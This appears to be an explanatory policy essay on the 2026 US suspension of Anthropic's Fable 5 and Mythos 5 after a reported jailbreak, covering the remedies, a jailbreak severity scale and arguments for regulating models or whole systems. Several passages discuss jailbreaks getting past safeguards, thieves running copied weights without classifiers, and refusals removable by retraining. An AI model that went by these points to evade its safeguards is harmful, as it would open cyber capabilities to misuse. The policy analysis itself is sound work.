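On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employs. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both products for every customer to be sure of complying. The order didn't require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out.

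The exact reason for the order is uncertain. The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, and Riegler and colleagues rely on Anthropic's statement that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government first let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on both products on 30 June.

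The remedies mostly concerned the safeguards and Anthropic's conduct. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that Anthropic introduced new classifiers and temporarily sent some routine programming tasks to Opus 4.8. According to a letter from the Commerce Secretary quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards, and report malicious activity.

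Riegler and colleagues see the episode as close to a natural experiment. They argue that the jailbreak was a finding about a system made up of a model, a prompt and a task, and that the government responded by restricting the model. It seems simpler to treat the prompt as the stimulus than as part of the system. Even so, if Anthropic's account is correct, the finding was about a product, the model with its safeguards, because a jailbreak has to get past a safeguard. It would have shown that the safeguards had missed something, not that the weights had a new capability.

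The order also covered Mythos 5, from which Anthropic had planned to lift some of the safeguards. Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, but only for selected users. This makes much more sense if the government was concerned about who could use the capability than if it was concerned that the model's weights contained it. Still, suspending everything that used the model may have been the quickest way to stop misuse while officials tested better safeguards.

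People also disagreed about how much the jailbreak added. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same software flaws without any bypass. It has since proposed a 0-to-4 scale for jailbreak severity that accounts for how much capability someone gains and how easily they can use it. A successful jailbreak still scores 0 if a publicly available tool could produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time with an equivalent scaffold.

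### Regulating the model or the system

A good reason to regulate models is that someone can copy the weights without a separate filter. A thief who copied Fable's weights would also have Mythos's weights, and could run them without Anthropic's classifiers. Developers who publish their weights can't recall the copies or make anyone keep a filter switched on. In both cases, the capabilities that matter are those the weights have after someone removes every safeguard that can be removed.

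Developers' tests also give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a developer has reason to be cautious even when its own tests look reassuring. Riegler and colleagues mainly argue for assessing systems, but they concede that this is the best argument for restricting access to a model. Before release, the developer may also be the only one able to run any tests, and a restriction on the model binds even people who would ignore a duty to assess their own scaffolds.

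One argument for regulating systems rather than weights is that Fable and Mythos have the same weights. A rule based only on the weights would have to treat them alike, although one is meant to refer requests for exploits to a weaker model and the other can write exploits for approved users. Such a rule would also give Anthropic no credit for improving the classifiers. Nor would it cover a modest model that becomes dangerous with a scaffold, because testing the model alone would not reveal the danger.

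Restricting one model may also bring only a short delay if other models can soon do the same things. Riegler and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which an early version of Mythos scored 68.6% on expert cyber tasks and another developer's model scored 71.4%. The other model also completed the Institute's simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, almost as often as the early Mythos. Riegler and colleagues accept that restrictions still delay particular attacks on particular products. Besides restrictions on models, they want whoever builds and controls a system to assess it.

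How much each argument counts depends on who controls the model's weights. While a company keeps them on its own servers, regulators can test the product to learn what customers can do with it, and test the weights to learn what a thief could do. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can build a different product from them. The company should then get no credit for a filter that users can leave out, and only limited credit for refusals that a little retraining might remove. It should get more credit for leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but only in proportion to how hard that knowledge is to put back.
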